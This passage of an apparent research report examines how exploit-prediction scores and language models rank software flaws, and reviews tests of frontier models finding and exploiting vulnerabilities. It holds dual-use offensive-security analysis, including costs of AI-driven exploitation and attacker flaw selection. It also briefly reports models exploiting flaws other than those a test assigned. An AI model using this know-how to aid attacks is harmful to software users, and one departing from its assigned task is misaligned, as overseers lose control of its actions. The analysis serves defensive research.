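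The Cyentia Institute found that 38% of current exploitation attempts targeted flaws published more than ten years earlier. This fits older data, in which Allodi and colleagues found that attackers were reluctant to replace an exploit that still worked.

The KEV lists suggest an even smaller share than 6%. CISA's list had 1,228 entries in December 2024, or 0.5% of all CVEs. VulnCheck's broader list has 4,599 entries, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), or between 1% and 2% of published flaws. The figures differ mainly because EPSS counts any detected attempt, while CISA requires evidence of real exploitation. CISA also leaves out flaws that have no remedy or don't matter to the US government or critical infrastructure.

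A rarely exploited flaw can still be important. If attacks on a flaw are seen at only one organization in 5,000, the exploit may hardly ever work, or a spy may be reserving it for a few ministries. Both cases can produce the same prevalence figure.

### Estimating which flaws attackers have already used

EPSS tends to score flaws too low when attackers are already exploiting them. Its makers train the model on the sensor record but don't give it that record as an input when it scores a flaw, so an attack this month doesn't directly raise the flaw's score next month. When they tried including the record, the model began to give low scores to any flaw that nobody had yet seen attacked, which defeated the purpose of the model.

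Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST white paper, propose a correction. (They describe EPSS as blind to past exploitation, which is slightly too strong, since version 3 does take a place on CISA's KEV list as one input.) Their metric, LEV, estimates the probability that somebody has already observed exploitation of a flaw. If p₁, p₂ and so on are its EPSS scores at the start of successive 30-day periods, then

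LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

The product is the chance that no attack on the flaw was observed in any period. One flaw in a WordPress plugin never had an EPSS score above 16% in the periods Mell and Spring checked, but after 20 periods its LEV was 70%. They suggest deciding what to fix by taking the higher of a flaw's EPSS and LEV scores, or 100% if the flaw is on a KEV list.

"Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities" proposes a metric, LEV, that estimates the probability that attackers have already exploited a flaw. The paper reports several hundred flaws with a LEV close to 100%, many of them missing from the known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) lists used for comparison. The metric implies that attackers had exploited at least 1.5% of flaws published since March 2023 and 14.6% of all flaws, though the paper warns that the older data contain more errors.

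The main difficulty is that small probabilities may not accumulate in this way. A score of 5% for 12 periods in a row gives a LEV of 46%. But if attackers constantly use one in twenty such flaws and never use the other nineteen, the chance that they have used any particular flaw is still 5% after a year. Mell and Spring acknowledge that the formula could amplify such errors, and that nobody yet knows its margin of error because the necessary data aren't public.

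### Whether the scores agree

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four scoring systems to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The systems were CVSS, EPSS, SSVC (a decision tree that sorts flaws by how urgently to act) and the Exploitability Index (which relies on a neural network). Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems.

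Some disagreement is expected, because a severe flaw is not necessarily a likely target. The results for the 1,226 flaws then on CISA's KEV list were more damaging to EPSS. Only 19.9% had ever had an EPSS score of 50% or more before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no score at all.

Koscinski and colleagues conclude that EPSS is unreliable as a predictor by itself, but their 50% cutoff makes it look worse than it is. If a thousand flaws each have a score of 10%, we would expect attackers to exploit about a hundred of them, and all of those would count as misses. Empirical Security's *Probability and Prediction* responds similarly to complaints that EPSS "failed to predict" something, arguing that no one can produce an exact list of next month's exploited flaws. Koscinski's study also used one score a month, which can miss a sudden rise, and many of the scores came from weaker early versions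 of EPSS.

A fairer test compares the same number of flaws from each system. Martinuz and Ceravolo did this for 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025, using each flaw's scores 30 days after publication. They took the 5% of flaws that scored highest in each system and counted how many CISA added to its KEV list over the next 180 days. Of the 40 flaws added, 16 were in the top 5% by EPSS and 5 were in the top 5% by CVSS. A random 5% would be expected to include 2.

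CVSS did poorly partly because it gives so many flaws the same score. Flaws tied at 9.8 filled 1,678 of its 1,919 places, and a tie-breaking rule based on publication date determined which ones were included. Even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have caught only 9. In the first quarter of 2026, CVSS caught 4 of 11 additions and EPSS caught 3, but the sample is very small and a different tie-breaking rule could have reversed the order.

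In each period, more than half of the additions were missed by both systems. This is much worse than the roughly 75% coverage EPSS achieved with 6% effort in Empirical Security's example. One reason may be that a KEV listing isn't the same as a detected attempt. Martinuz and Ceravolo also excluded flaws already on the list and considered only recently published ones, whereas the company's figure includes old flaws that attackers never stopped using. EPSS therefore seems much better at identifying the kinds of flaw attackers already use than at predicting which new flaws they will use.

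### What predictability implies about attackers

Attackers are selective about which flaws they use, and public information partly predicts their choices. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) combined CVSS with two free sources, EPSS scores and CISA's list of exploited flaws, in a simple rule that covered 85.6% of the exploited flaws in its data while cutting urgent work by about 95%. Attackers can download the same data, so some of the benefit of choosing flaws well was available to both sides before language models could help. A language model's contribution to ranking flaws is therefore only what it adds to these free scores.

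Attackers probably gain less from EPSS than defenders do. Defenders want to know which flaws many different attackers will try, while an attacker needs a flaw that a particular victim has and hasn't fixed. A high score may just mean that other criminals have already exploited the flaw and that defenders are hurrying to install the fix.

Attackers can be predictable without choosing well. EPSS predicts what they will do, which could differ from what would pay best. Published exploit code is an important predictor, which suggests that many attackers take whatever is ready to use. The scores don't show whether the flaws they pass over are more lucrative or worthless, so better advice could help them a lot or very little.

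AI could also make attackers less predictable. Published exploit code is a good predictor of which flaws attackers will use, partly because writing an exploit takes skill and time. If an AI model can write one from the description of a flaw, attackers will depend less on published code, and it may predict their choices less well.

### What the scores leave out

Jonathan Spring made an influential case against relying on EPSS in a 2022 post for CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws. Spring belonged to the EPSS group but had also helped write SSVC, which is something of a competitor. The post was about version 2 of EPSS.

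Its main criticism was that "exploited in the wild" meant something much narrower than it sounds. A flaw counted as exploited only if a sensor on a network monitored by one of two companies detected an attempt to exploit it. Sensors detect only what they have rules for, and only about 10% of CVEs had such a rule. The rest could not count as exploited, even if attackers were using them.

Limited detection also affects the concentration figures. Jacobs and colleagues found attempts against 6.4% of flaws in data that end the same year. If sensors could detect attacks on only about 10% of flaws, attackers may have tried more than half of the flaws those sensors covered. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of sensors. Companies presumably write detection rules for the flaws they expect attackers to use, so the share attacked among the remaining flaws is probably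 far lower. Still, EPSS may partly predict which flaws security companies watch. The record also overstates exploitation in some cases, because it includes failed attempts and some harmless probing by researchers.

The sensors also cover some places much better than others. Spring noted that EPSS gave low scores to flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in internet-connected devices, and Jacobs and colleagues agree that their sensors are poorly suited to industrial and medical equipment. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, compared scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers struck in 2015. EPSS scores for substation equipment were very low, which they attribute to criminals having no easy way to make money from attacking it. That may be right, but an attacker who wants to cut off a country's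 electricity isn't after money, and missing sensors would also produce low scores.

Spring also complained that only a few people could see the code and data behind the scores. Outsiders can check the published scores against KEV lists, as Martinuz and Ceravolo did, but they still can't rerun the company's own comparison of versions 4 and 5.

The EPSS group has partly answered its critics. Its published guidance, which Mell and Spring reprint, calls the scores "pre-threat intelligence" and says to set them aside when there is direct evidence that attackers are using a flaw. Version 3 drew on four sources of attack data instead of two, and Jacobs and colleagues argue that these plausibly represent mass exploitation, though not every kind of attack. The critics have also moved closer to EPSS. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* explains how to use the scores as an input to SSVC, and Spring later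 co-wrote the LEV paper, which depends entirely on EPSS scores.

EPSS scores only flaws with a CVE entry, which excludes misconfigurations and most zero-days until they become public. It also uses no information about victims. Sophos points out that the score isn't the likelihood that attackers will target a particular organization. EPSS can therefore inform flaw choice, but not victim choice or path choice.

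Finally, Jacobs and colleagues suggest that attackers might respond to the scores by planting misleading signals on sites such as GitHub or Twitter, or by switching to low-scoring flaws that defenders have put off fixing. In 2023 they knew of no evidence that attackers had done either. Switching makes little sense while so many companies leave popular flaws unpatched for months, and it means giving up exploits that already work. It would make more sense if most defenders followed the same scores and AI had made new exploits easy to develop.

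## How well language models rank known flaws

EPSS works from a fixed list of facts about each flaw. A language model can read the security advisory, news reports and mailing-list discussions, so it might notice signs of danger that EPSS misses. In *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed experiments on ranking flaws and related tasks. They started with 197 records and kept 23 studies published between 2024 and 2026. Seven of these deal with prioritization, though two are mainly about repairing code.

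Models did best on narrow labeling tasks, such as assigning a severity level to a flaw, and worse at predicting what attackers would do. Ullah and colleagues rate them "competitive but not decisive" against EPSS at predicting exploitation.

Some work described as prioritization measures severity instead. Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning*, asked models to estimate a flaw's CVSS score from a short piece of code. The small model they recommend to companies that can't send code to outside services had a typical error of about 2.6 points on the 10-point scale. Even perfect CVSS scores would be of limited use for prioritization, because severity is a weak predictor of attacks. Language models are also not always the best tool for labeling flaws. When Talibzade, Drago and Bergadano (2025) compared ways of classifying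 CVE entries, a simple method based on word frequencies did best, with 74% accuracy.

Ullah and colleagues also conclude that language models' advantage over older methods isn't stable from one period to another. But the one study they cite for this tested only language models, so it can show that the models' accuracy varies over time and can't show whether their advantage over older methods does.

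### Judging how urgent a flaw is

*Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could apply the SSVC decision tree. The researchers used four models that are now old (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1), having ruled out the stronger models of the time as too expensive.

For each of 384 flaws, a model answered four questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw?
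- Could an attacker automate the exploitation?
- How much technical damage would it do?
- How badly would it affect the organization's mission or people's wellbeing?

For the last question, the prompt described a power plant, a supermarket or a leisure center. The researchers ran the answers through the decision tree, which gives one of four recommendations, from "Track" (no action yet) to "Act" (fix it immediately). They compared the results with CISA's assessments. They used twelve prompt styles and ran each three times, for a total of 165,888 queries.

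They scored the answers with F1, which combines efficiency and coverage:

F1 = 2 × efficiency × coverage / (efficiency + coverage).

A perfect score is 1. Gemini scored highest on every question, with 0.79 for exploitation, 0.66 for automation, 0.65 for technical damage and 0.43 for mission and wellbeing. Prompts with worked examples generally led to better scores than those with only instructions.

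The final recommendations were much worse. Most flaws belong in the "Track" category, so a model can often match CISA by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the power plant scenario, the four models' kappas for agreement with CISA were between 0.06 and 0.10. A model would have a kappa of 0.10 if it agreed with CISA 55% of the time when chance alone would give 50%. DeepSeek did somewhat better when near misses earned partial credit. All four models overstated the urgency of flaws more often than they understated it.

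Gemini's 0.79 for exploitation mostly reflects its ability to read the prompt, not to predict attacks. The question was whether the flaw had already been exploited or an exploit existed, and the prompts included whatever the database recorded about the flaw's exploit status.

### Ranking flaws with newer models

*POLAR* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that uses more recent models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. A model separates the flaws mentioned in a report and collects evidence on each, such as published exploit code or an entry on CISA's KEV list. It then works out a CVSS score for each flaw and uses the dated evidence to estimate the chance of exploitation within 30 days. POLAR combines the two into a ranking.

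POLAR with GPT-5 scored 87.3% on a measure that rewards putting the most urgent flaws in the top five places. GPT-5 without POLAR scored about 60%, as did AutoCVSS, an earlier system that ranks flaws by having a language model predict their severity. POLAR also ordered about 89% of pairs of flaws correctly, compared with about 72% for AutoCVSS.

However, the "right order" came from CVSS and EPSS. A model that judged a flaw more accurately than EPSS would have lost points for disagreeing with it, so this test can't show an improvement on EPSS. The test also favors POLAR over systems that predict only severity, because the answer key includes likelihood of exploitation. Forecasting attacks contributed little to the score. When Tang and colleagues removed that step, GPT-5's score fell only from 87.3% to 83.8%, and the score of an older model, Llama 3, rose slightly.

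In a smaller test that is more relevant to what a language model might add, Tang and colleagues gave POLAR flaws with incomplete records, as if the CVE entry or severity score didn't exist yet. They call these "zero-day" flaws, but the test doesn't require that anyone was exploiting them. POLAR scored 71.2%, a language model alone 60.3%, and an "EPSS-inspired" ranking 53.8%. This suggests reading scattered reports helps most when the official record is incomplete. But the "EPSS-inspired" ranking wasn't EPSS, and the paper doesn't explain how that ranking worked or where the correct order came from in this test.

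### Predicting exploitation

Iannone, Sellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Early and Realistic Exploitability Prediction of Just-Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities*, tested how well models predict exploitability when a CVE entry first appears, which is when defenders know least about the flaw. The models used only the entry's original description and any earlier online discussion. The researchers ran 22 rounds of tests on data from 147,900 flaws, each time training models on older flaws and testing them on newer ones.

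They were unusually careful about dates. If the first exploit for a 2003 flaw appeared in 2006, a model tested as of December 2005 had to treat the flaw as unexploited. They also left out unexploited flaws less than 532 days old, because an exploit might still appear. In their data, the first exploit took 194 days to appear on average, and 90% of exploits appeared within 532 days.

The best conventional method reached an F1 of 0.49. Five language models predicted "no exploit" for every flaw. Accuracy alone could hide this failure, because about 84% of the flaws had no public exploit and always answering "no" would be right that often. These were BERT-type models, far smaller than today's chatbots, so their failure is little evidence about current systems. The study also counted a flaw as exploitable if somebody had published exploit code, even if attackers never used it.

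The most direct comparison with EPSS is Empirical Security's *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task*. The company gave GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 the public records of 50,000 flaws and asked for the probability that attackers would exploit each one in the next 30 days. A defender who could fix 10% of all flaws would fix about 20% of the exploited ones by following GPT-4o mini or Claude, about 35% by following Gemini, and 80% by following EPSS.

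Fixing a random 10% would cover about 10%, so the language models had some ability to rank flaws. Their efficiency dropped sharply after about 15% coverage. Empirical Security suspects that public reports of exploitation ran out at that point. If so, the models were good at recognizing flaws that people had already reported as exploited, but poor at predicting which others would be exploited.

Empirical Security has an interest in this result because it develops EPSS and sells a competing model, which it says would cover 95%. EPSS also had better information, since it learns from millions of records of past attacks, while the language models saw mainly public text. A language model with the same records might do much better, though the gap between 35% and 80% is large.

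### Why random splits mislead

Researchers often test a prediction method on a random part of their data that they set aside, but with language models this can give a very misleading result.

A language model can score well on old flaws because its training text may already report which ones were exploited. Suppose attackers exploited 50 of 1,000 flaws published in 2024, and a researcher tests a model on 200 of the 1,000, picked at random. About 10 of the 200 were exploited. If the model's training text runs to the end of 2025, and news stories and KEV lists had named all 10 by then, the model can identify them from that text. For flaws published after the training text ends, there are no such reports to draw on, and the model may do no better than chance. Picking the test flaws at random doesn't fix this, because the training text is newer than all of them.

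Asking a model to pretend it's still 2024 isn't a reliable solution either. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) found that models often used later knowledge despite instructions not to, and no style of prompt consistently prevented it. Testing only on flaws published after the model's training ended is better, but that date can be hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that the cutoff dates models give for themselves are unreliable and that several models seem to have more than one partial cutoff, possibly from different stages of training.

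The study behind the review's claim about instability did split its flaws by date. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, gave three of the models from their earlier work 192 flaws from before the models' 2023 cutoffs and 192 from after. The models' average F1 was 0.393 on the older flaws and 0.437 on the newer ones, the opposite of what would be expected if they were relying on memory.

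Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that the training text contained outdated and contradictory reports about the older flaws, which confused the models. That's possible, but the difference is small and could be due to chance (p = 0.075). The statistical test treats 144 combinations of model, prompt and question as independent, although they all used the same flaws, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value implies. The two groups of flaws may also have differed in difficulty. The prompts for 20 of the 384 flaws also included text from CISA's KEV list, which reveals that attackers have used them. This result is therefore weak evidence against the concern that the models rely on memory.

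A fair test would use flaws published after the model's training ended and give the model only information that was public on the day of the prediction. It would count attacks on every flaw for the same length of time, such as the next 30 days, because otherwise attackers would have had longer to exploit the flaws published earlier. It would also compare the model with that day's EPSS scores, because attackers can already get those for free. None of these studies clearly does all of this.

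| Study | Separates past from future | Same period for every flaw | Compares with EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iannone and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Al Haddad and colleagues (2025) | No | No | No |
| Al Haddad and colleagues (2026) | Yes, at the models' stated cutoffs | No | No |
| Tang and colleagues | Only in the evidence given to the model | Yes, 30 days | No, EPSS is part of the answer key |
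| Empirical Security | Unclear | Yes, 30 days | Yes |

The simplest solution is to record models' predictions today and check them in a month. This would also be cheap, since Empirical Security's 150,000 predictions cost $2,400, or 1.6 cents each.

### What defenders' triage shows about attackers

Attackers and defenders rank the same flaws, but a defender knows which programs are on the network. A defender also has to deal with every flaw an intruder might use, while an attacker needs only one that works.

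Low coverage is therefore a much bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. In the earlier EPSS example, attackers tried to exploit about 9,800 flaws in a month. A model that identified only a fifth of them would be disastrous for a defender but would still give an attacker almost 2,000 flaws to choose from. The attacker cares more about whether the first few suggestions are good, and none of the three models in Empirical Security's test reached 70% efficiency at any cutoff.

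Cost also matters less to attackers than to defenders. Empirical Security calculates that scoring 250,000 flaws every hour with all three models would cost $288,000 a day, which is a good argument against using them this way for defense. But an attacker doesn't need to rescore every flaw every hour. Ranking 1,000 flaws once with one model would cost $16, at 1.6 cents per flaw.

The models tend to exaggerate urgency, which could lead attackers to try useless exploits. A criminal who scans the whole internet loses little by trying one, but a spy who does so against a well-defended ministry might be caught.

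Of the questions Al Haddad and colleagues asked, only the one about mission and wellbeing depended on the organization rather than the flaw, and the models answered it worst. This is weak evidence that models would be bad at matching a flaw to a victim, since the organizations were invented and the question was about harm rather than what software the victim runs. An attacker would want to know which flaw is most likely to work against a particular company, given everything visible from outside. A language model might help with this because it can read about the company as well as the flaw, but these studies didn't test that.

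The studies don't support the claim that AI has greatly improved the choice of flaws. EPSS did far better than language models in the one direct comparison. POLAR's high scores come from a test that partly used EPSS to set the correct answers. The evidence against large gains is also limited, because the direct comparison used models now well behind the best available.

EPSS leaves limited room for improvement in predicting which flaws attackers in general will use. In the earlier example, attackers later exploited nearly half of the flaws EPSS selected, so even perfect predictions would only roughly double that share. At 10% effort, EPSS already covers 80% of exploited flaws, so a perfect model could raise coverage by at most a quarter. Larger gains would have to come from choosing flaws that suit a particular victim, or from writing exploits for the many flaws that attackers now ignore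 because no exploit exists.

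## Tests of AI models at finding and exploiting flaws

There is much stronger evidence that AI helps attackers find and exploit flaws than that it helps them rank flaws. Much of the evidence on finding and exploiting flaws concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could start fixing important software before similar models became widely available.

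### What Mythos Preview found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests. Carlini also led the 2025 paper on how AI could make small victims worth attacking. The researchers put the model on an isolated machine with a program and its source code, asked it to find a security flaw, and left it to work.

The model found thousands of flaws that it rated high or critical in severity, and exploited flaws it found in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an outsider crash the machine. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other flaws. For comparison, Conti's ten-person team for researching victims cost about $20,000 a month. A search of FFmpeg,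 a heavily tested video-processing library, cost roughly $10,000 and found a flaw that people and automated tools had missed for 16 years.

Outsiders couldn't check most of this at the time, because developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic was withholding details of the rest. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them and to within one level in 98%. The estimate of how many flaws are truly severe is an extrapolation from that sample. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, provided some confirmation. According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Mozilla's April release included 271 fixes for flaws found with Mythos Preview, more than 20 times its monthly average.

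Mythos Preview was also much better than earlier models at turning flaws into exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. With no help after the initial request, it also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gives an outsider complete control of some servers. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning.

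These results strongly support the view that AI helps attackers most by finding flaws. If a new flaw that works against fully patched victims now costs a few thousand dollars, many more attackers can afford one. The upfront cost of new exploits also becomes a much weaker reason to reuse old ones.

### Whether finding or exploiting improved more

Carlini and colleagues also ran their models on roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-step scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds, more than twice as many as either of two older models. It also reached the top of the scale, full control of what the program does, on ten targets, while the older models had reached it on none. The improvement was therefore much larger for severe, exploitable results than for crashes in general.

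Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reaches a similar conclusion in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests that mostly measure exploitation and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on discovery was harder to interpret. Among 21 major software organizations, newly recorded high- and critical-severity flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million worth of model use to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer library, had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four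 false alarms. Curl is only one program, and an unusually well-examined one, but this result suggests that earlier tools were already good at finding flaws.

Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably comes mostly from raising fewer false alarms and judging more accurately which flaws are serious. If so, part of the apparent progress in finding flaws is progress in choosing among them.

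### Results from later models

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability. This means that with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts supervised the model but could not give it ideas. The model had the source code and could use up to 64 helper agents. It took 29 hours to find new flaws in a widely used browser and combine them into an exploit that broke out of the browser's protections. The experts then found that the browser version tested lacked some of the usual defenses, and the model needed another 12 hours to make the exploit work on the official release. In a hardened operating system, the model got from an ordinary user's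 account to full control in under 12 hours.

The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first four rows are OpenAI's launch figures, as reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the fifth is from OpenAI's system card. The last is from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside security company Irregular on tests it ran with OpenAI.

| Test | The model's task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
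|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in JavaScript software and trigger them | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit a known flaw, starting from a description and a way to trigger it | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench | Exploit a known flaw, starting from a description and the fix | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | The same, with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends | 11.5% | 39.0% |
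| Sandbox Bench | Find and exploit flaws, almost all previously unknown | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| FrontierCyber | Break into real systems with no planted flaw | 15.0% | 38.1% |

Sol could already find most of the flaws in SEC-bench Pro, which left Astra little room to improve. Astra's largest relative gains were on tests that required exploiting new or recent flaws. This fits the pattern with Mythos Preview, although the tests use different software and the percentages aren't directly comparable.

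In the two ExploitBench rows, both models scored more than 60 points lower on the recent flaws than on the original set. OpenAI suspects that exposure to old flaws in training inflated the original scores. The recent flaws may also be harder to exploit, since the original set contains only flaws that experts knew or strongly suspected to be exploitable in this way. Astra's 39% on recent flaws is still probably a better guide than its 100% on the original set to what it can do with a flaw published this week. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview also sped up the work, turning newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks.

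Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. In one of its successes against a browser component, the testers had switched off a defense that a real attacker would also have to defeat. However, OpenAI's experts saw the model defeat a browser's full defenses. The results may differ because the targets were different or because the model had different amounts of time and help.

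Anthropic's Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview at exploitation, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. Epoch AI also reports that an older Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, completed none of the multi-stage attacks in another test by Irregular. That result is little evidence about Google's current models, or about finding flaws specifically.

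### The value of knowing where to look

Two sets of tests from 2025 were meant to measure finding a flaw separately from exploiting one. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but their designs are still useful.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, used 40 flaws in 25 real software systems. Companies had paid people between $10 and $30,485 for reporting each one. Every flaw gave rise to three tasks:

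- **Detect.** The model gets the code and a running copy of the system, and must find a flaw and prove it with an exploit.
- **Exploit.** The model also gets the details of a particular flaw, and must exploit that one.
- **Patch.** The model gets details of the flaw and must fix it without breaking the program.

The main check on a "detect" answer is to run the exploit on the flawed version and on fixed versions. If the exploit works on the flawed version but fails once one particular flaw is fixed, the model must have found that flaw.

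With three attempts per task, the best scores were 12.5% for detecting, 67.5% for exploiting and 90% for patching. The first two came from different models, however, so the gap between them exaggerates the difference for any one model. Comparing each model with itself gives a rough estimate of how often it could find a flaw at all, because

success without a hint ≈ chance of finding a flaw × chance of exploiting it once found.

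| Model and software | Detect | Exploit | Implied chance of finding a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with OpenAI's Codex | 12.5% | 47.5% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 with Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 with the researchers' software | 5% | 67.5% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the researchers' software | 2.5% | 40% | 6% |

Finding flaws limited these models more than exploiting them did on this software. Perfect knowledge of where to look would have raised o3's success rate from 12.5% to 47.5%, while perfect skill at exploitation would have raised it only to 26%.

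These estimates are very rough. A score of 12.5% is only five successes. The "exploit" task also gives the model a specific goal and any details needed to reach it, in addition to the flaw's location. The flaws a model finds by itself may also be unusually easy to exploit.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two intermediate levels of information. When they told the models only what type of weakness to look for, the rewards for the flaws the models found rose from $9,700 to $18,705 across all eight systems. Because there are fewer than 1,000 standard types, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model could work through the list. But trying every type would cost up to a thousand times as much and only roughly double the rewards. The approach would make sense only if the model could first guess which types were likely in a given program.

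*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) compared the same models with and without the short public description of a flaw from the US government's database. Without the description, the model had to find a way in by itself. The tests used 40 web applications with critical-severity flaws published in May and June 2024. To succeed, the model had to achieve any one of eight harmful results, such as reading a secret database table or logging in as the administrator.

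The size of the gap is uncertain because the published figures conflict. The paper's results section gives success rates of up to 13% without the description and 25% with it, using GPT-4o and five attempts, but its introduction gives 13% as the best result with the description. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper that collects scores on this test, lists 10% without and 12.5% with, a difference of one application out of 40. The description may therefore have doubled the success rate or made almost no difference. *CyberEvolver* also notes that an audit found problems with how the original test judged success.

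AutoGPT, one of the three systems that Zhu and colleagues tested, did better without the description because it found flaws that were easier to exploit than the one described. In a payroll program, for example, it got in through the login form instead of the page named in the catalogue entry. A description gives the location of only one flaw, which helps only if that flaw is a good one to use.

OpenAI retired CVE-Bench in September 2026 because its models had reached the top of the scale. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had been running 34 of the 40 applications without giving the models the description or the source code. A model that can score near the maximum without the description can gain very little from having it. Knowing where to look therefore helps much less in small web applications than it did in 2025, though the flaws are old enough that some models may have memorized them.

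In harder software, the bottleneck seems to have moved from finding flaws to exploiting them. Sol found 79.1% of the flaws in SEC-bench Pro but exploited only 30.3% of those in ExploitGym, even though it was told about each flaw. Epoch AI reports an estimate that only 60% to 70% of the ExploitGym flaws can be exploited at all. Similarly, Opus 4.6 could find flaws in Firefox but hardly ever exploit them. Browsers and operating systems have many layers of defense against exploitation, while a flaw in a web application often gives the attacker something useful immediately.

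### Choosing where to search

A model that searches a large program for flaws has to decide which code to focus on. Before each search, Anthropic's researchers had the model rank every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and the search started with the highest-ranked files. At the end, another copy of the model read each report and filtered out flaws that were real but unimportant.

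The OpenBSD search gives some idea of how much good choices could save. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, about one four-hundredth of the total, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would find it. Comparing those two costs overstates the waste, since other runs also found things. If the search found 40 flaws, the average cost was about $500 per flaw, still ten times the cost of the run that found the 27-year-old one.

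Carlini and colleagues also gave the same model a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025 and asked which ones might be exploitable. It picked 40 and then wrote working exploits for more than half of them. This task is close to choosing which flaw to attack, and the result seems more impressive than the ranking results for older models. But the model tried only the flaws it had picked, so there is no way to tell whether the 60 it rejected were worse candidates. It also judged only whether it could exploit a flaw, not whether any worthwhile victim still has it.

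Models sometimes choose which flaw to exploit even when a test assigns one. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview broke into 226 of the 898 targets in ExploitGym, but used the assigned flaw in only 157 cases. The test doesn't count the other 69 as successes, although a real attacker wouldn't care how the model got in. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead.

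Finding flaws and choosing targets overlap, because deciding which file to search and deciding which company to attack both mean judging where limited effort will achieve the most. Choosing a file depends on the code, which the model can read, while choosing a company depends on things like its ability to pay or the state of its backups, which these tests don't include. People also made the largest choices before the tests began, when they decided that browsers and operating systems were worth searching.

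### From a flaw to an exploit to harm

Finding a flaw doesn't guarantee a usable exploit. Cheng and colleagues point out that many older tests required only a *proof of concept*, which shows that a flaw exists but not that an attacker could do any damage. Mythos Preview found several flaws in Linux that an outsider could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it couldn't exploit any of them because of Linux's other defenses. It had more success with attacks that start from an ordinary account on the machine, which an attacker would have to get some other way. In nearly a dozen of these cases, it combined two to four flaws. It also found a flaw in software that cloud companies use to keep customers' systems apart, but couldn't turn that into a working exploit either.

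Most of the tests supplied the source code. This limitation matters less than it used to, since Mythos Preview has found flaws in commercial software by reconstructing the code from the finished program. Astra, given four attempts at each problem, fully solved 99.2% of the problems in a test of understanding programs without their source code. The lack of defenders is probably a more serious limitation. A model that spends 29 hours attacking a copy of a browser in a laboratory can fail hundreds of times without consequences, and so can an attacker who practices in private. But a real victim may be watching for intruders or may have repaired the flaw before the exploit is used, and the tests don't include these defenses. OpenAI also tested Astra with access that ordinary users don't have.

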